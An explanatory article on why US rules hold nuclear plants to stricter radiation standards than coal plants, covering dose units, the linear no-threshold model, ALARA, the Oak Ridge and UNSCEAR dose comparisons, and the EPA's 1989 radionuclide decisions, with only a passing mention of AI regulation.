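# Why nuclear power is held to stricter radiation and accident standards than coal, and what that implies for AI

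## What does it mean to say that nuclear power faces stricter standards than coal?

Governments regulate coal and nuclear plants very differently. In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor. It must keep the radiation released in normal operation within tight limits and satisfy the regulator that a severe accident is very unlikely. A company that burns coal needs no comparable licence, and strong federal limits on coal smoke date only from the Clean Air Act of 1970. Yet Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 0.03 for nuclear. The same contrast comes up in debates about how strictly governments should regulate artificial intelligence, a new technology that might cause a rare disaster.

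Supporters of nuclear power often call the contrast unfair. An article in the American Nuclear Society's *Persistent Prejudice Against Nuclear* series calls it an "outright double standard", so clear that the industry might have a case in court under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order of May 2025, argues that regulators who work to remove trivial nuclear risks ignore the risks of the alternatives, including harmful pollution. Together, these complaints make the strong claim that regulators force nuclear operators to spend heavily against a hazard that may be close to nil, while letting coal plants do many times more harm. On this view, where the expense keeps a reactor from opening, people breathe coal smoke instead.

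That claim bundles together three comparisons, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Routine radiation.** Both kinds of plant release some, because coal contains traces of uranium and thorium, so here one can compare the same hazard from two sources.
- **Accidents.** A reactor accident can spread contamination over a whole region. Coal has its own accidents, in mines especially, but a failure at a coal plant cannot do that.
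- **Ordinary air pollution.** This harm comes almost entirely from coal, and the issue is how many deaths the rules allow.

A person could think the radiation limits absurdly tight and still want reactors to meet a very demanding accident standard.

### How the two plants work and how they do harm

A coal plant burns powdered coal to boil water, and the steam spins a turbine that drives a generator. The smoke carries ash, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Filters and scrubbers catch much of this in a modern plant, but some escapes, and the escaped gases react in the air to form more particles far downwind.

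The particles that do the most harm to health are those under 2.5 micrometres across, called fine particulate matter, or PM2.5. They are about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair, small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and the smallest pass into the blood. Breathing them for years raises the risk of heart attack, stroke, lung cancer and chronic lung disease. Because doctors can't trace one patient's heart attack to a particular chimney, researchers compare death rates in dirtier and cleaner air to estimate how many deaths would not have happened without the pollution.

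A nuclear plant has the same steam, turbine and generator as a coal plant, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms, so there is no fire or smoke. In normal operation it releases small amounts of radioactive gas and water. The larger danger is the fuel, because the fragments of split atoms are intensely radioactive and keep producing heat after the operators shut the reactor down. Pumps must keep cooling the fuel. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive material may escape through the barriers around it.

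Radiation of this kind can break the DNA in living cells. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Biological Effects of Radiation*, a damaged cell may repair itself, die and be replaced, or make a faulty repair. A very large dose kills so many cells that organs begin to fail. At Chernobyl, the Soviet plant where a reactor exploded in 1986, 134 workers and firefighters developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within three months. A small dose causes no immediate symptoms, but the concern is that a faulty repair may lead to cancer years or decades later.

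### Measuring a dose

Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy left in the body, so regulators weight doses for harm. US regulations, for example, count energy from alpha particles as 20 times as harmful as the same amount from X-rays, and they apply further weights for the organs that receive it. Most of the world measures the weighted dose in sieverts. American regulators use the rem, and for small doses the millirem, a thousandth of a rem. One millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) is 100 millirem.

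Natural radiation provides a reference point for these units. Everyone receives it from radon gas, rocks, food and space. The average American gets about 310 millirem a year this way. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic* (2024) puts the worldwide average at about 3.0 millisieverts, or 300 millirem, with averages in different places ranging from 1 to 14 millisieverts. Older works give a worldwide average of 2.4 millisieverts. The estimate rose because the committee had more data and better methods, not because radiation increased, according to the Australian radiation agency ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026).

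The table compares some other doses with natural background radiation. Its figures come from UNSCEAR, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backgrounder and, for the X-rays, the commission's *Doses in Our Daily Lives*.

| Dose | Millirem | Millisieverts |
|---|---|---|
| One dental X-ray | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| A year near a nuclear power facility, in general | no more than a few | no more than a few hundredths |
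| One chest X-ray | 10 | 0.1 |
| A year of natural background, US average | 310 | 3.1 |
| A year from all sources, US average | 620 | 6.2 |
| Level below which data show no firm link to cancer | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Chernobyl workers with acute radiation sickness | 80,000 to 1,600,000 | 800 to 16,000 |

People living near a nuclear plant receive roughly a hundredth as much radiation from it as they do from natural sources. Moving from a low-radiation part of the United States to Colorado, which has high altitude and uranium-rich soil, would increase a person's exposure by more than living near the plant does.

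### Does a tiny dose do any harm?

Much of the debate over nuclear rules is about how to treat doses of that size. Regulators use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, so no dose is perfectly safe.

LNT makes it possible to add up risk across a crowd. The collective dose is the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives, in man-sieverts. An Oxford review, which the trade press summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*, estimated that if 100 people each briefly received 100 millisieverts, about one of them would develop cancer because of it. Those 100 people have a collective dose of 10 man-sieverts. Now take a million people who receive one millirem each. Their collective dose is also 10 man-sieverts, and a strict reading of LNT implies one extra cancer among them too. (Many scientists would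 reduce that figure somewhat, since the body seems to cope better with small or slow doses.)

No study could detect that one case, because in the same Oxford estimate 420,000 of the million people get cancer from other causes. The evidence for LNT comes mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan and from patients who had radiation treatment, and most of their doses were far higher than those a plant's neighbours receive. At lower doses, any effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in cancer rates, so counting cases has not settled whether there is one.

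The 2025 executive order declared that models of this kind lack a sound scientific basis and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider them. In its July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the agency acknowledged that the linear model discounts what biologists know about cell repair and may overstate the risk at very low doses. But it found no accepted alternative ready for use and kept the model as the basis for its limits. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1,000 millirem. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it leaves open whether a few millirem a year do any harm.

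Regulators drew a further rule from LNT. If every dose carries some risk, operators should reduce doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. This rule is usually called ALARA, for "as low as is reasonably achievable". The eCFR's *General Provisions*, part of the online US code of regulations, define it as making every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, taking account of technology, cost and the public interest in nuclear energy. The eCFR's *Radiation protection programs* section legally requires licence holders to apply ALARA to the public as well as to workers.

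The ALARA principle requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", so its strictness depends on what counts as reasonable. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that an operator could comply without using every possible method or reaching the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it wrote that practice had drifted from this, and that people had come to expect operators to use any available way to reduce a dose, however small the benefit. The agency suggested that ALARA, by holding back nuclear energy, may do society more harm than the doses it prevents. It proposed replacing the principle with set dose levels that trigger particular precautions, while leaving the main dose limits unchanged.

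Pappas (2026) warned in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the NRC's rule change could expose people living near nuclear facilities to higher doses than they receive now. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the change removes ambiguity and does not lower the bar (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The rule was still pending in late August 2026 (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

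### Two agencies, two bodies of law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and other users of nuclear material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its radiation rules apply to its licence holders. Burning coal doesn't require an NRC licence, so the rules don't cover the uranium and thorium in coal smoke.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates air pollution under the Clean Air Act. It limits how much PM2.5 outdoor air may contain and what power plants may emit, and state agencies issue many of the permits. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the EPA also sets general radiation standards for the environment outside nuclear plant boundaries.

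People who compare "the standard" for nuclear with "the standard" for coal are usually comparing the work of different officials under different statutes. NRC staff ask whether a licensed plant gives adequate protection to the people around it. EPA staff who work on air quality start from the air that people breathe, which many sources pollute at once. Their limits are also in different units, so somebody has to convert both millirem and micrograms of dust per cubic metre into a risk of death before anyone can tell which limit is stricter.

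### What "stricter" can mean

The legal limit is the most obvious measure of strictness, but it is often the least informative. The NRC's limit, for example, does not look extreme on its own. It allows licence holders to expose a member of the public to 100 millirem a year above background, about a third of the dose from natural sources.

The public generally receives far less radiation from nuclear plants than the general limit allows. UNSCEAR found that public doses from nuclear power facilities generally do not exceed a few tens of microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year, or a few millirem. Doses are this low partly because narrower rules and ALARA apply beneath the general limit. Changing what inspectors expect could therefore affect plants considerably, while changing the general limit might have no effect. A coal plant's emissions can also differ from its permitted level, falling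 well below it or, if enforcement is weak, exceeding it.

A rule can also be stricter in the sense that it requires more money to be spent per death averted, which is what economists usually mean when they call a rule too strict. Suppose a nuclear operator spends $1 million to avoid one man-sievert of collective dose. On the Oxford figure, ten man-sieverts cause about one cancer, so the operator is paying $10 million for each cancer prevented, and more for each death, since not every cancer kills. If a filter on a coal plant saves a life for a tenth of that, the same money would do more good there. To guide such decisions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a dollar value for a unit of dose avoided, and it reports that the industry's own benchmarks are generally significantly higher. The calculation depends on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, however. If a few millirem do no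 harm, spending to avoid them saves nobody, and the cost per death averted has no upper bound.

A standard can be strict by one of these measures and lenient by another. A tight limit may cost almost nothing to meet, while a loose one may be ruinously expensive for an old plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that its 2026 proposal, including its changes to ALARA, would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. That is a small saving if ALARA holds back nuclear energy, as its critics say. Either ALARA costs existing operators less than those critics suppose, or most of its cost lies in things the estimate leaves out, such as reactors that were never built.

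### Possible reasons for the gap

If nuclear power does face the stricter standard, there are several possible explanations. People may fear a rare catastrophe, with or without good reason, more than the same number of deaths spread out over time. They may have a novelty bias, demanding more safety from a hazard than its risk warrants because it is new. Or the causes may be legal and institutional, since nuclear power developed under a federal licensing agency, whereas coal, as the physicist Bernard Cohen points out in *Nuclear Power*, became indispensable long before many people worried about its smoke.

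## Do coal plants release more radiation than nuclear plants?

In normal operation, a coal plant exposes the public to about as much radiation as a nuclear plant of the same size, or somewhat more, but both doses are tiny. The best-known comparison is *Radiological Impact of Airborne Effluents of Coal-Fired and Nuclear Power Plants* (McBride, Moore and colleagues, 1977), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. People often cite it to claim that coal is "more radioactive" than nuclear power, which goes well beyond its findings.

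### How the radioactivity reaches people

Coal contains a few parts per million of uranium and thorium, which decay very slowly into a series of other radioactive elements. The uranium series runs through radium, radon gas and polonium to a stable form of lead, according to EPRI (2016), the research institute of the US electricity industry. The whole series has had time to build up in coal underground, so the coal that plants burn contains radium and polonium as well as uranium.

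When coal burns, the carbon leaves as gas and most of the minerals stay in the ash. If a tenth of the coal is ash, the ash has about ten times the coal's concentration of uranium. The fine ash, called fly ash, rises with the smoke, while the heavier ash collects at the bottom of the furnace. At the Allen plant near Memphis, the fly ash contained 30 parts per million of uranium. Radon escapes up the chimney, but it adds almost nothing to the neighbours' radiation dose.

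A small share of the fly ash from a modern coal plant escapes the filters. Rain washes it onto crops and pasture, and it reaches people through vegetables, beef and milk. In the Oak Ridge model, food accounts for 94% of the whole-body dose from a coal plant, and inhaled ash accounts for most of the rest. Earlier researchers had counted only what people breathed in, so they missed the main route of exposure.

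The ash that a plant catches holds most of the coal's radioactivity. In the 1970s operators generally flushed it with water into ponds, from which radioactive elements can leach into streams and groundwater. Coal miners also receive a larger collective dose than any other group of workers in electricity generation, although better conditions have reduced it, according to the UN Information Service's *New UN study assesses radiation exposure from electricity generation technologies* (2017).

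A reactor's routine releases are mostly gases. Splitting uranium produces xenon and krypton, and a little of each leaks from the fuel into the cooling water, along with some radioactive iodine. Reactors also produce carbon-14 and tritium, which are radioactive forms of carbon and hydrogen. Operators filter the gases and hold them while the short-lived ones decay, then vent the rest. The xenon and krypton drift away without settling on the ground. Vegetation absorbs carbon-14 as carbon dioxide, and in the Oak Ridge model carbon-14 accounts for more than half of the surrounding population's whole-body dose.

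### The Oak Ridge comparison

McBride and colleagues modelled a coal plant and two nuclear plants, each of 1,000 megawatts. One nuclear plant had a boiling-water reactor, in which steam from the reactor drives the turbine directly. The other had a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps the water around the fuel in a separate sealed loop. The team placed all three plants at the same imaginary Midwestern site, with the weather of St Louis and 3.5 million people living within 88.5 kilometres.

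They assumed that the coal contained 1 part per million of uranium and 2 of thorium, and that 1% of the ash escaped. A plant of this size burns about 2.3 million tonnes of coal a year, which contains about 2.3 tonnes of uranium, so it releases 23 kilograms of uranium and 46 kilograms of thorium through the chimney. For the reactors, they used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimates of releases from plants with typical equipment.

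The table shows the resulting doses. The first three columns of figures are for a person who lives 500 metres from the plant and grows all their food there. The last three are collective doses for the 3.5 million people, with a 100-metre chimney on the coal plant. Each figure includes the dose that people would receive over 50 years from radioactive material they took in during one year.

| Organ | Neighbour, coal (mrem) | Neighbour, boiling-water (mrem) | Neighbour, pressurised-water (mrem) | Population, coal (man-Sv) | Population, boiling-water (man-Sv) | Population, pressurised-water (man-Sv) |
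|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Bone | 18.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Lungs | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Thyroid | 1.9 | 36.9 | 3.8 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Kidneys | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Liver | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Spleen | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For the surrounding population, the coal plant gives every organ but one a higher dose than either reactor does. For the closest neighbour, the results are mixed, and the boiling-water reactor gives the highest whole-body dose. Coal compares worse with the reactors across the whole region than close to the plant because much of a reactor's radioactive gas decays before it travels far, while the uranium, thorium and radium in coal ash last for centuries or longer.

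Coal's largest dose is to bone, because the body treats radium much as it treats calcium. The exception is the thyroid, a gland in the neck that concentrates iodine. The model boiling-water reactor releases about 12 times as much iodine-131 as the pressurised-water reactor. The Oak Ridge team estimated a thyroid dose of 36.9 millirem from these releases, assuming that a dairy cow grazed at the plant boundary all year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated 11.7 millirem from the same releases. A real reactor would have had to keep this dose within a design guide of 15 millirem.

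### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The results depend most on the assumption that people get all their food locally, which few do. Reducing that share to 10% cut the coal plant's collective whole-body dose from 0.21 to 0.032 man-sieverts. The boiling-water reactor's fell to 0.052 and the pressurised-water reactor's to 0.041, so coal went from the highest of the three to the lowest. At 30% local food, coal's dose was again the highest, by a small margin. For bone, coal gave the highest dose even with no local food.

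The assumption about the coal itself probably understates the dose from coal plants. *Radiological impact of airborne effluents of coal and nuclear plants*, the version of the comparison that the same team published in *Science* in 1978, describes 1 part per million of uranium and 2 of thorium as approximately the US average. The 1977 report includes a survey of 799 American coal samples with ordinary averages of 1.8 and 4.7. The team relied on geometric means, which give less weight to a few very radioactive coals. Some samples had more than 40 parts per million of uranium. *Quantification and Radiological Risk Estimation Due to the Presence of Natural Radionuclides*, a study of Nigerian coal, gives similar world averages from UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which convert to about 1.6 parts per million of uranium and 5 of thorium. Putting the American averages into the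 Oak Ridge team's own formula roughly doubles the coal plant's whole-body dose.

The radiation dose from a coal plant rises in proportion to the share of its ash that escapes. New federal rules required plants to limit this to about 1%, but American coal plants released an average of 8% in 1972, and some older plants released much more. At 8%, the closest neighbour's whole-body dose would be about 15 millirem a year and the bone dose about 146. The claim that coal plants expose the public to far more radiation than reactors is therefore fairly accurate for the older, dirtier plants.

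With average coal, good filters and a realistic diet, the whole-body doses from the three plants are similar. The finding that coal gives a higher dose is well supported for doses to bone and for coal plants with poor filters. A well-filtered coal plant could give a higher or lower whole-body dose than a nuclear plant.

McBride and colleagues counted only the plants' releases into the air. They left out liquid releases because nobody knew how fast radioactive material leached from coal ash. They also left out everything that happens away from the power station, such as uranium mining, fuel production and waste storage for nuclear, and mining for coal. They did not consider accidents or coal's non-radioactive pollution. The Allen plant provided data on coal and ash, but nobody measured the doses. The team said its models of how radioactive material travels to people rested on limited data.

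### UNSCEAR's worldwide comparison

In a study released in 2017, UNSCEAR covered much of what Oak Ridge had left out. It estimated exposure from each fuel's entire cycle, including mining, using 2010 as the reference year.

UNSCEAR estimated the public's collective dose from coal power generated in 2010 at 670 to 1,400 man-sieverts, depending on the age of the plants, and the dose from nuclear power at 130, according to World Nuclear News' *UNSCEAR studies radiation exposure from electricity*. Coal's dose was 5 to 11 times as large, but coal also produced 40% of the world's electricity that year, compared with nuclear's 13%, so about a factor of three comes from coal's larger output.

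A fairer comparison is for the same amount of electricity. A gigawatt-year is what a 1,000-megawatt plant generates running nonstop for a year. UNSCEAR's figures are 0.7 to 1.4 man-sieverts per gigawatt-year for coal and 0.43 for nuclear. Coal's dose is about 1.6 to 3.3 times as high, but the committee described the two as about the same, which is reasonable given how many assumptions go into each figure. World Nuclear News, an industry outlet, opened its article by calling public exposure from nuclear power "just a fraction" of that from coal, which is true of the totals but exaggerates the difference between the two technologies.

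The ranking also depends on how many years of exposure one counts. Some of the nuclear industry's releases, such as carbon-14, stay radioactive for thousands of years and spread around the world. They give each person an extremely small dose, but the doses add up to a large total across billions of people and many generations. Over hundreds of years, the public's collective dose from nuclear power exceeds that from coal. If workers are included, coal's collective dose is higher even over 500 years, largely because of its miners. The earlier dispute about the linear no-threshold model also covers whether to add up such small doses over centuries.

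UNSCEAR warned that its findings could not by themselves show that one technology is preferable to another. For example, *The radioecological footprint of electricity production by wind turbines* (Bittner, Gellermann and Walther, 2023) later applied UNSCEAR's measure to a turbine whose generator uses magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. The ore contains thorium, and dust from mining and smelting it exposes people in northern China, many of them in the large city of Baotou. Using cautious assumptions and limited data, the paper estimates a collective dose of about 1.15 man-sieverts per gigawatt-year. That is within UNSCEAR's range for coal and nearly three times its figure for nuclear, yet nobody would conclude that wind turbines are as harmful as coal plants. UNSCEAR's comparison also covers only normal operation, and a serious reactor accident can cause a collective dose many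 orders of magnitude larger than a year of routine releases.

### What "coal is more radioactive" gets wrong

People who repeat the slogan confuse the dose people receive with the amount of radioactive material a plant releases. That amount is measured in curies, and one curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second. The Oak Ridge coal plant releases between one and two curies a year, nearly all of it radon, while the pressurised-water reactor releases about 14,000, mostly xenon. The doses are still similar, because xenon passes through the body and blows away, while radium from the coal plant gets into food and then into bone.

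The difference is even greater for the material that stays inside the plant. All the uranium, thorium and decay products in a year's supply of coal come to roughly 15 curies. The reactor vents nearly a thousand times that amount as gas, and this gas is only the small part that leaks out of the fuel. Fuel fresh from a reactor would quickly kill an unshielded person standing beside it, while a heap of coal ash would do no noticeable harm. Nuclear waste is therefore far more radioactive than coal ash, despite claims to the contrary. But a nuclear plant contains nearly all of its intensely radioactive material, while a coal plant lets a little of its weakly radioactive material escape.

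Routine radiation doses from coal and nuclear plants are comparable, so it makes sense to ask why the limits on those doses differ. But the similarity has no bearing on how well a reactor should contain its fuel.

### One neighbour's yearly dose

The simplest way to judge an individual's dose from living near a plant is to compare it with the 310 millirem that the average American receives from nature each year. The table does this for the whole-body doses from Oak Ridge and for doses reported by two European sources. The European Nuclear Society's *radiation exposure power plants* gives dose ranges for the most exposed spot near each kind of plant. Zeevaert, Sweeck and Vanmarcke (2005) measured the radioactivity of the coal and escaping fly ash at Langerlo, a modern Belgian plant, and modelled the dose to the plant's most exposed neighbours after 70 years of operation.

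| Source | Plant | Millirem a year | Share of US natural background | Time to receive the same dose from nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBride and colleagues | Coal, 1% ash release | 1.9 | 0.6% | 2 days |
| McBride and colleagues | Boiling-water reactor | 4.6 | 1.5% | 5 days |
| McBride and colleagues | Pressurised-water reactor | 1.8 | 0.6% | 2 days |
| European Nuclear Society | Hard coal | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.03% to 0.13% | 3 to 11 hours |
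| European Nuclear Society | Nuclear | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.003% to 0.16% | 17 minutes to 14 hours |
| Zeevaert and colleagues | Modern coal, Langerlo | 0.005 | 0.002% | 8 minutes |

These estimates use different methods, so the gap between 1.9 and 0.005 millirem for coal doesn't measure how much filters improved between 1977 and 2005. Part of the gap surely comes from Oak Ridge's deliberately pessimistic assumption that a neighbour eats only food from beside the plant. Even that neighbour would receive less radiation from the plant in a year than an average American receives from natural sources in a week.

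### Radiation as a share of coal's harm

By a rough calculation, radiation would account for less than one in a thousand of the deaths from coal, even if the linear model holds at these very low doses and every resulting cancer is fatal. A gigawatt-year is about 8.8 terawatt-hours, so UNSCEAR's figures for coal come to between 0.08 and 0.16 man-sieverts per terawatt-hour. On the Oxford estimate of one cancer for every 10 man-sieverts, that would cause at most 0.016 cancers per terawatt-hour. Our World in Data estimates that coal as a whole causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour.

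Radiation is a small part of the harm even from dirtier coal plants, because they release more of every pollutant. For Chinese coal plants, the campaign group WePlanet cites an estimate of 77 deaths per terawatt-hour in *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026). If these plants released ten times as much radiation as UNSCEAR's highest figure, that radiation would still cause only about one in 500 of those deaths. Removing all the radioactivity from coal would therefore prevent very few of the deaths it causes.

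## How do the rules for routine radiation treat the two kinds of plant?

American regulators limit the radiation from a nuclear plant's normal operation in several overlapping ways, but they set no limit on the radiation from a coal plant's chimney. The EPA considered a radiation standard for coal plants in 1989 and decided against it. The legal limits on reactors are fairly loose, but reactor doses stay far below them because of the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the equipment that engineers installed to satisfy it, and the habits of operators and inspectors.

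### The limits on a reactor

The eCFR's *Dose limits for individual members of the public* sets the NRC's general limit at 100 millirem a year. An operator who can show a need may ask the NRC to allow up to 500 millirem.

The same regulation requires reactor operators to meet a tighter EPA standard for the uranium fuel cycle, which includes uranium mills, fuel factories and reactors. Together, these facilities may not give anyone more than 25 millirem a year to the whole body, or 75 millirem to the thyroid. The standard counts radiation from air, water and the plant itself, and the NRC enforces it.

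Reactors also have their own design guides, set out in the NRC's *Appendix I to Part 50* (2014). A company that wants to build a reactor must show that its liquid releases will give nobody more than 3 millirem a year, and its gases no more than about 5. A separate guide allows 15 millirem to any one organ from radioactive iodine and particles. If one quarter's releases would give someone more than half the dose allowed for the year, the operator must find the cause, start to correct it and report to the NRC within 30 days.

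Converting these numbers into risks makes them easier to compare with the rules for other pollutants. In its 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes that each rem (1,000 millirem) adds 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The table uses that figure, and therefore the linear no-threshold model, to calculate the risk to someone who receives the same dose every year for 70 years.

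| Rule or measurement | Millirem a year | Added cancer deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| NRC limit for the public | 100 | 3,500 |
| EPA limit for the whole fuel cycle | 25 | 875 |
| EPA limit on releases to air (1989) | 10 | 350 |
| Design guides for one reactor's releases to air, all types combined | about 6 | 210 |
| Design guide for one reactor's liquid releases | 3 | 105 |
| Highest dose from air releases at any US reactor site, from 1988 data | no more than 1 | 35 |

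The NRC's limit of 100 millirem a year is not strict by the standards of environmental law, because a person who received that dose every year would have about a 1 in 290 chance of dying from it. The highest dose that the EPA calculated for any reactor site was a hundredth of the limit.

### Where the low design guides came from

In December 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC existed, told operators to keep radioactive releases "as low as practicable", but gave no numbers. It proposed numerical guides in June 1971, and the hearings on them took 25 days and produced 4,172 pages of transcript. According to the NRC's *Opinion of the Commission*, which announced the final guides in 1975, the participants generally agreed that the rule needed numbers but disagreed about whether reactors could meet the proposed ones, and at what cost.

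The final guides were looser than the 1971 proposal, which aimed to hold doses to the whole body, the skin and the thyroid to 5 millirem each for all the reactors on a site combined. The NRC applied its guides to each reactor separately and raised the skin and thyroid figures to 15 millirem, because the evidence showed that engineers could not reliably achieve 5. Iodine in milk was the difficulty for the thyroid.

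So the guides describe what good equipment could do in the early 1970s. Nobody had found that doses became dangerous above 5 millirem. The commission stressed that the guides "are not radiation protection standards". For protection it relied on the public limit, then 500 millirem a year, and it thought that any harm even at that level would be too rare to detect. In the same opinion it adopted the newer phrase "as low as is reasonably achievable", which the International Commission on Radiological Protection had recently introduced to express the same idea more clearly.

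The NRC also added a cost test. After meeting the guides, a designer must install any further proven equipment that reduces the collective dose within 50 miles for less than $1,000 per man-rem (a hundredth of a man-sievert). Published estimates of the value of avoiding a man-rem ranged from about $10 to $980, and one participant in the hearings had suggested $1,000 because it was slightly more cautious than the highest estimate. The commission accepted this "purely as an interim measure" and promised a hearing to find a better value, but the $1,000 figure was still in the regulation in 2014.

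At the NRC's current estimate of radiation risk, $1,000 per man-rem comes to $2 million per cancer death prevented, in 1975 dollars. The commission has since published a value of $5,200 per man-rem, in 2014 dollars, for use in its decisions. That comes to about $10 million per death prevented, close to the value other American agencies place on saving a life. At the official value, then, ALARA does not require extravagant spending, though operators often spend more per man-rem than that.

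### The EPA's test for hazardous air pollutants

Radioactive releases to the air also come under the Clean Air Act. Section 112 of the act required the EPA to limit each hazardous pollutant to a level that protects public health with "an ample margin of safety". In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the industrial chemical vinyl chloride, that the agency had to decide what was safe before considering cost. The EPA responded with a two-step test, which it explained in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Radionuclides* (1989).

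In the first step, the EPA decides what risk is acceptable, looking only at health. It estimates the added risk of fatal cancer for the person most exposed to a source, assuming that person breathes the pollutant around the clock for 70 years. It presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, which is roughly an American's lifetime chance of dying by tripping and falling, according to an EPA survey of everyday risks. But it also considers how many people face the risk and how many deaths it expects in all.

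In the second step, the agency sets the legal standard. It decides whether to reduce the risk further, and now it may consider cost and technology. It tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million.

The test did lead to stricter limits for some plants. Elemental phosphorus plants, which extract phosphorus from a slightly radioactive ore, exposed their closest neighbours to a risk of 570 in a million. The EPA found this unacceptable and cut each plant's limit on radioactive polonium releases from 21 curies a year to 2.

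The NRC's general limit of 100 millirem a year looks very permissive by this measure, because a lifetime at that dose carries 35 times the risk that the EPA presumes to be acceptable from a hazardous air pollutant. In 1989 the EPA rejected comparisons with natural background, on the grounds that a source is not acceptable just because nature does more harm. Some defenders of a looser approach make that comparison, pointing out that 100 millirem is less than natural background. The agency estimates that natural background carries a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, and people can do little about most of it.

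### What the EPA decided about coal in 1989

In 1984 the EPA chose not to regulate radioactive releases to air from either coal-fired boilers or fuel-cycle facilities. Environmental groups sued, and after the vinyl chloride ruling the agency agreed to reconsider. It then applied the two-step test to both kinds of facility in the same rule.

| | Uranium fuel cycle | Coal-fired boilers |
|---|---|---|
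| Facilities | about 135 | more than 1,500 |
| Risk to the most exposed person | 150 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Estimated cancer deaths a year | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Stricter option considered | a limit of 1 millirem | new filters on existing boilers |
| Deaths the option would prevent | fewer than 1 in 100 years | 0.4 a year |
| Decision | limit of 10 millirem a year | no radiation standard |

For the fuel cycle, the EPA judged that the risk of 150 in a million near a uranium mill was essentially the same as its benchmark of 100 in a million, given the uncertainties. It estimated that only about 60 people faced a risk above the benchmark. The closest neighbours of its model reactors faced a risk of only 3 to 5 in a million. The EPA concluded that current releases were safe enough. To keep them from rising, it set the limit at 10 millirem, about the existing dose near the mill.

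The 10 millirem limit allows more risk than the 150 in a million shown in the table. Elsewhere in the rule, the agency equates 1 millirem a year with a risk of about 30 in a million, so a person who received the full 10 would face a risk of about 300 in a million. The agency could accept this limit because it expected nearly all facilities to stay well under it.

For coal, the EPA reached the same conclusion about safety. The most exposed person's risk was well below the benchmark, and the rest of the harm was spread thinly, and in the agency's words "very evenly and equitably", over almost the whole population. The EPA then considered requiring existing boilers to have electrostatic precipitators, which use an electric charge to pull ash out of the smoke. This would have halved the estimated deaths from radiation but cost $6.1 billion a year, or about $15 billion for each cancer death prevented.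 The agency decided against it, adding that new boilers already had to meet tighter limits on ash, so the radiation would fall as old boilers closed.

The EPA regulated nuclear power, which caused 0.1 deaths a year, and not coal, which caused 0.8, but those totals make the decision look more like favouritism than it was. Half of the coal deaths came from industrial boilers that generated no public electricity. Coal power plants caused the other 0.4, and they produced about three times as much electricity as reactors did at the time, so the two did similar harm by radiation per unit of electricity. The filters would also have failed the NRC's own cost test, because they cost thousands of times more per death prevented than the $2 million implied by $1,000 per man-rem.

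The decision has two weaknesses. First, the EPA considered only requiring expensive filters or having no rule at all, when it could have capped coal boilers at their existing releases, as it did for nuclear facilities, at little cost. Second, and more importantly, it counted only radiation when it argued against the filters. The filters would have caught all kinds of fine ash, and the EPA acknowledged in a note beneath its cost table that reducing particles would bring further health benefits, but it gave no figure for them. Radiation is such a small part of coal's harm that a calculation limited to radiation will nearly always come out against controls.

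### Why the EPA withdrew its limit for reactors

The 10 millirem limit never took effect for power reactors. The NRC objected that two agencies would be regulating the same releases under different rules, and the EPA put the limit on hold. In 1990 Congress allowed the EPA to defer to the NRC wherever the NRC's own programme gave the public an ample margin of safety. The EPA therefore had to find out how much radiation people living near reactors were actually receiving.

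The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Radionuclide Emissions* (1995) reports that no site with a power reactor operating in 1988 exposed its nearby residents to a calculated dose above 1 millirem, even for the most exposed person. The EPA used each plant's releases from 1988, or from a more typical year if that year's had been unusually low. Collective doses around reactors had also fallen steadily since 1975, even though more people lived near the plants and the plants ran more of the time. The Oak Ridge study also calculated doses rather than measuring them, but the EPA started from the releases that plants had reported and used local data where it could.

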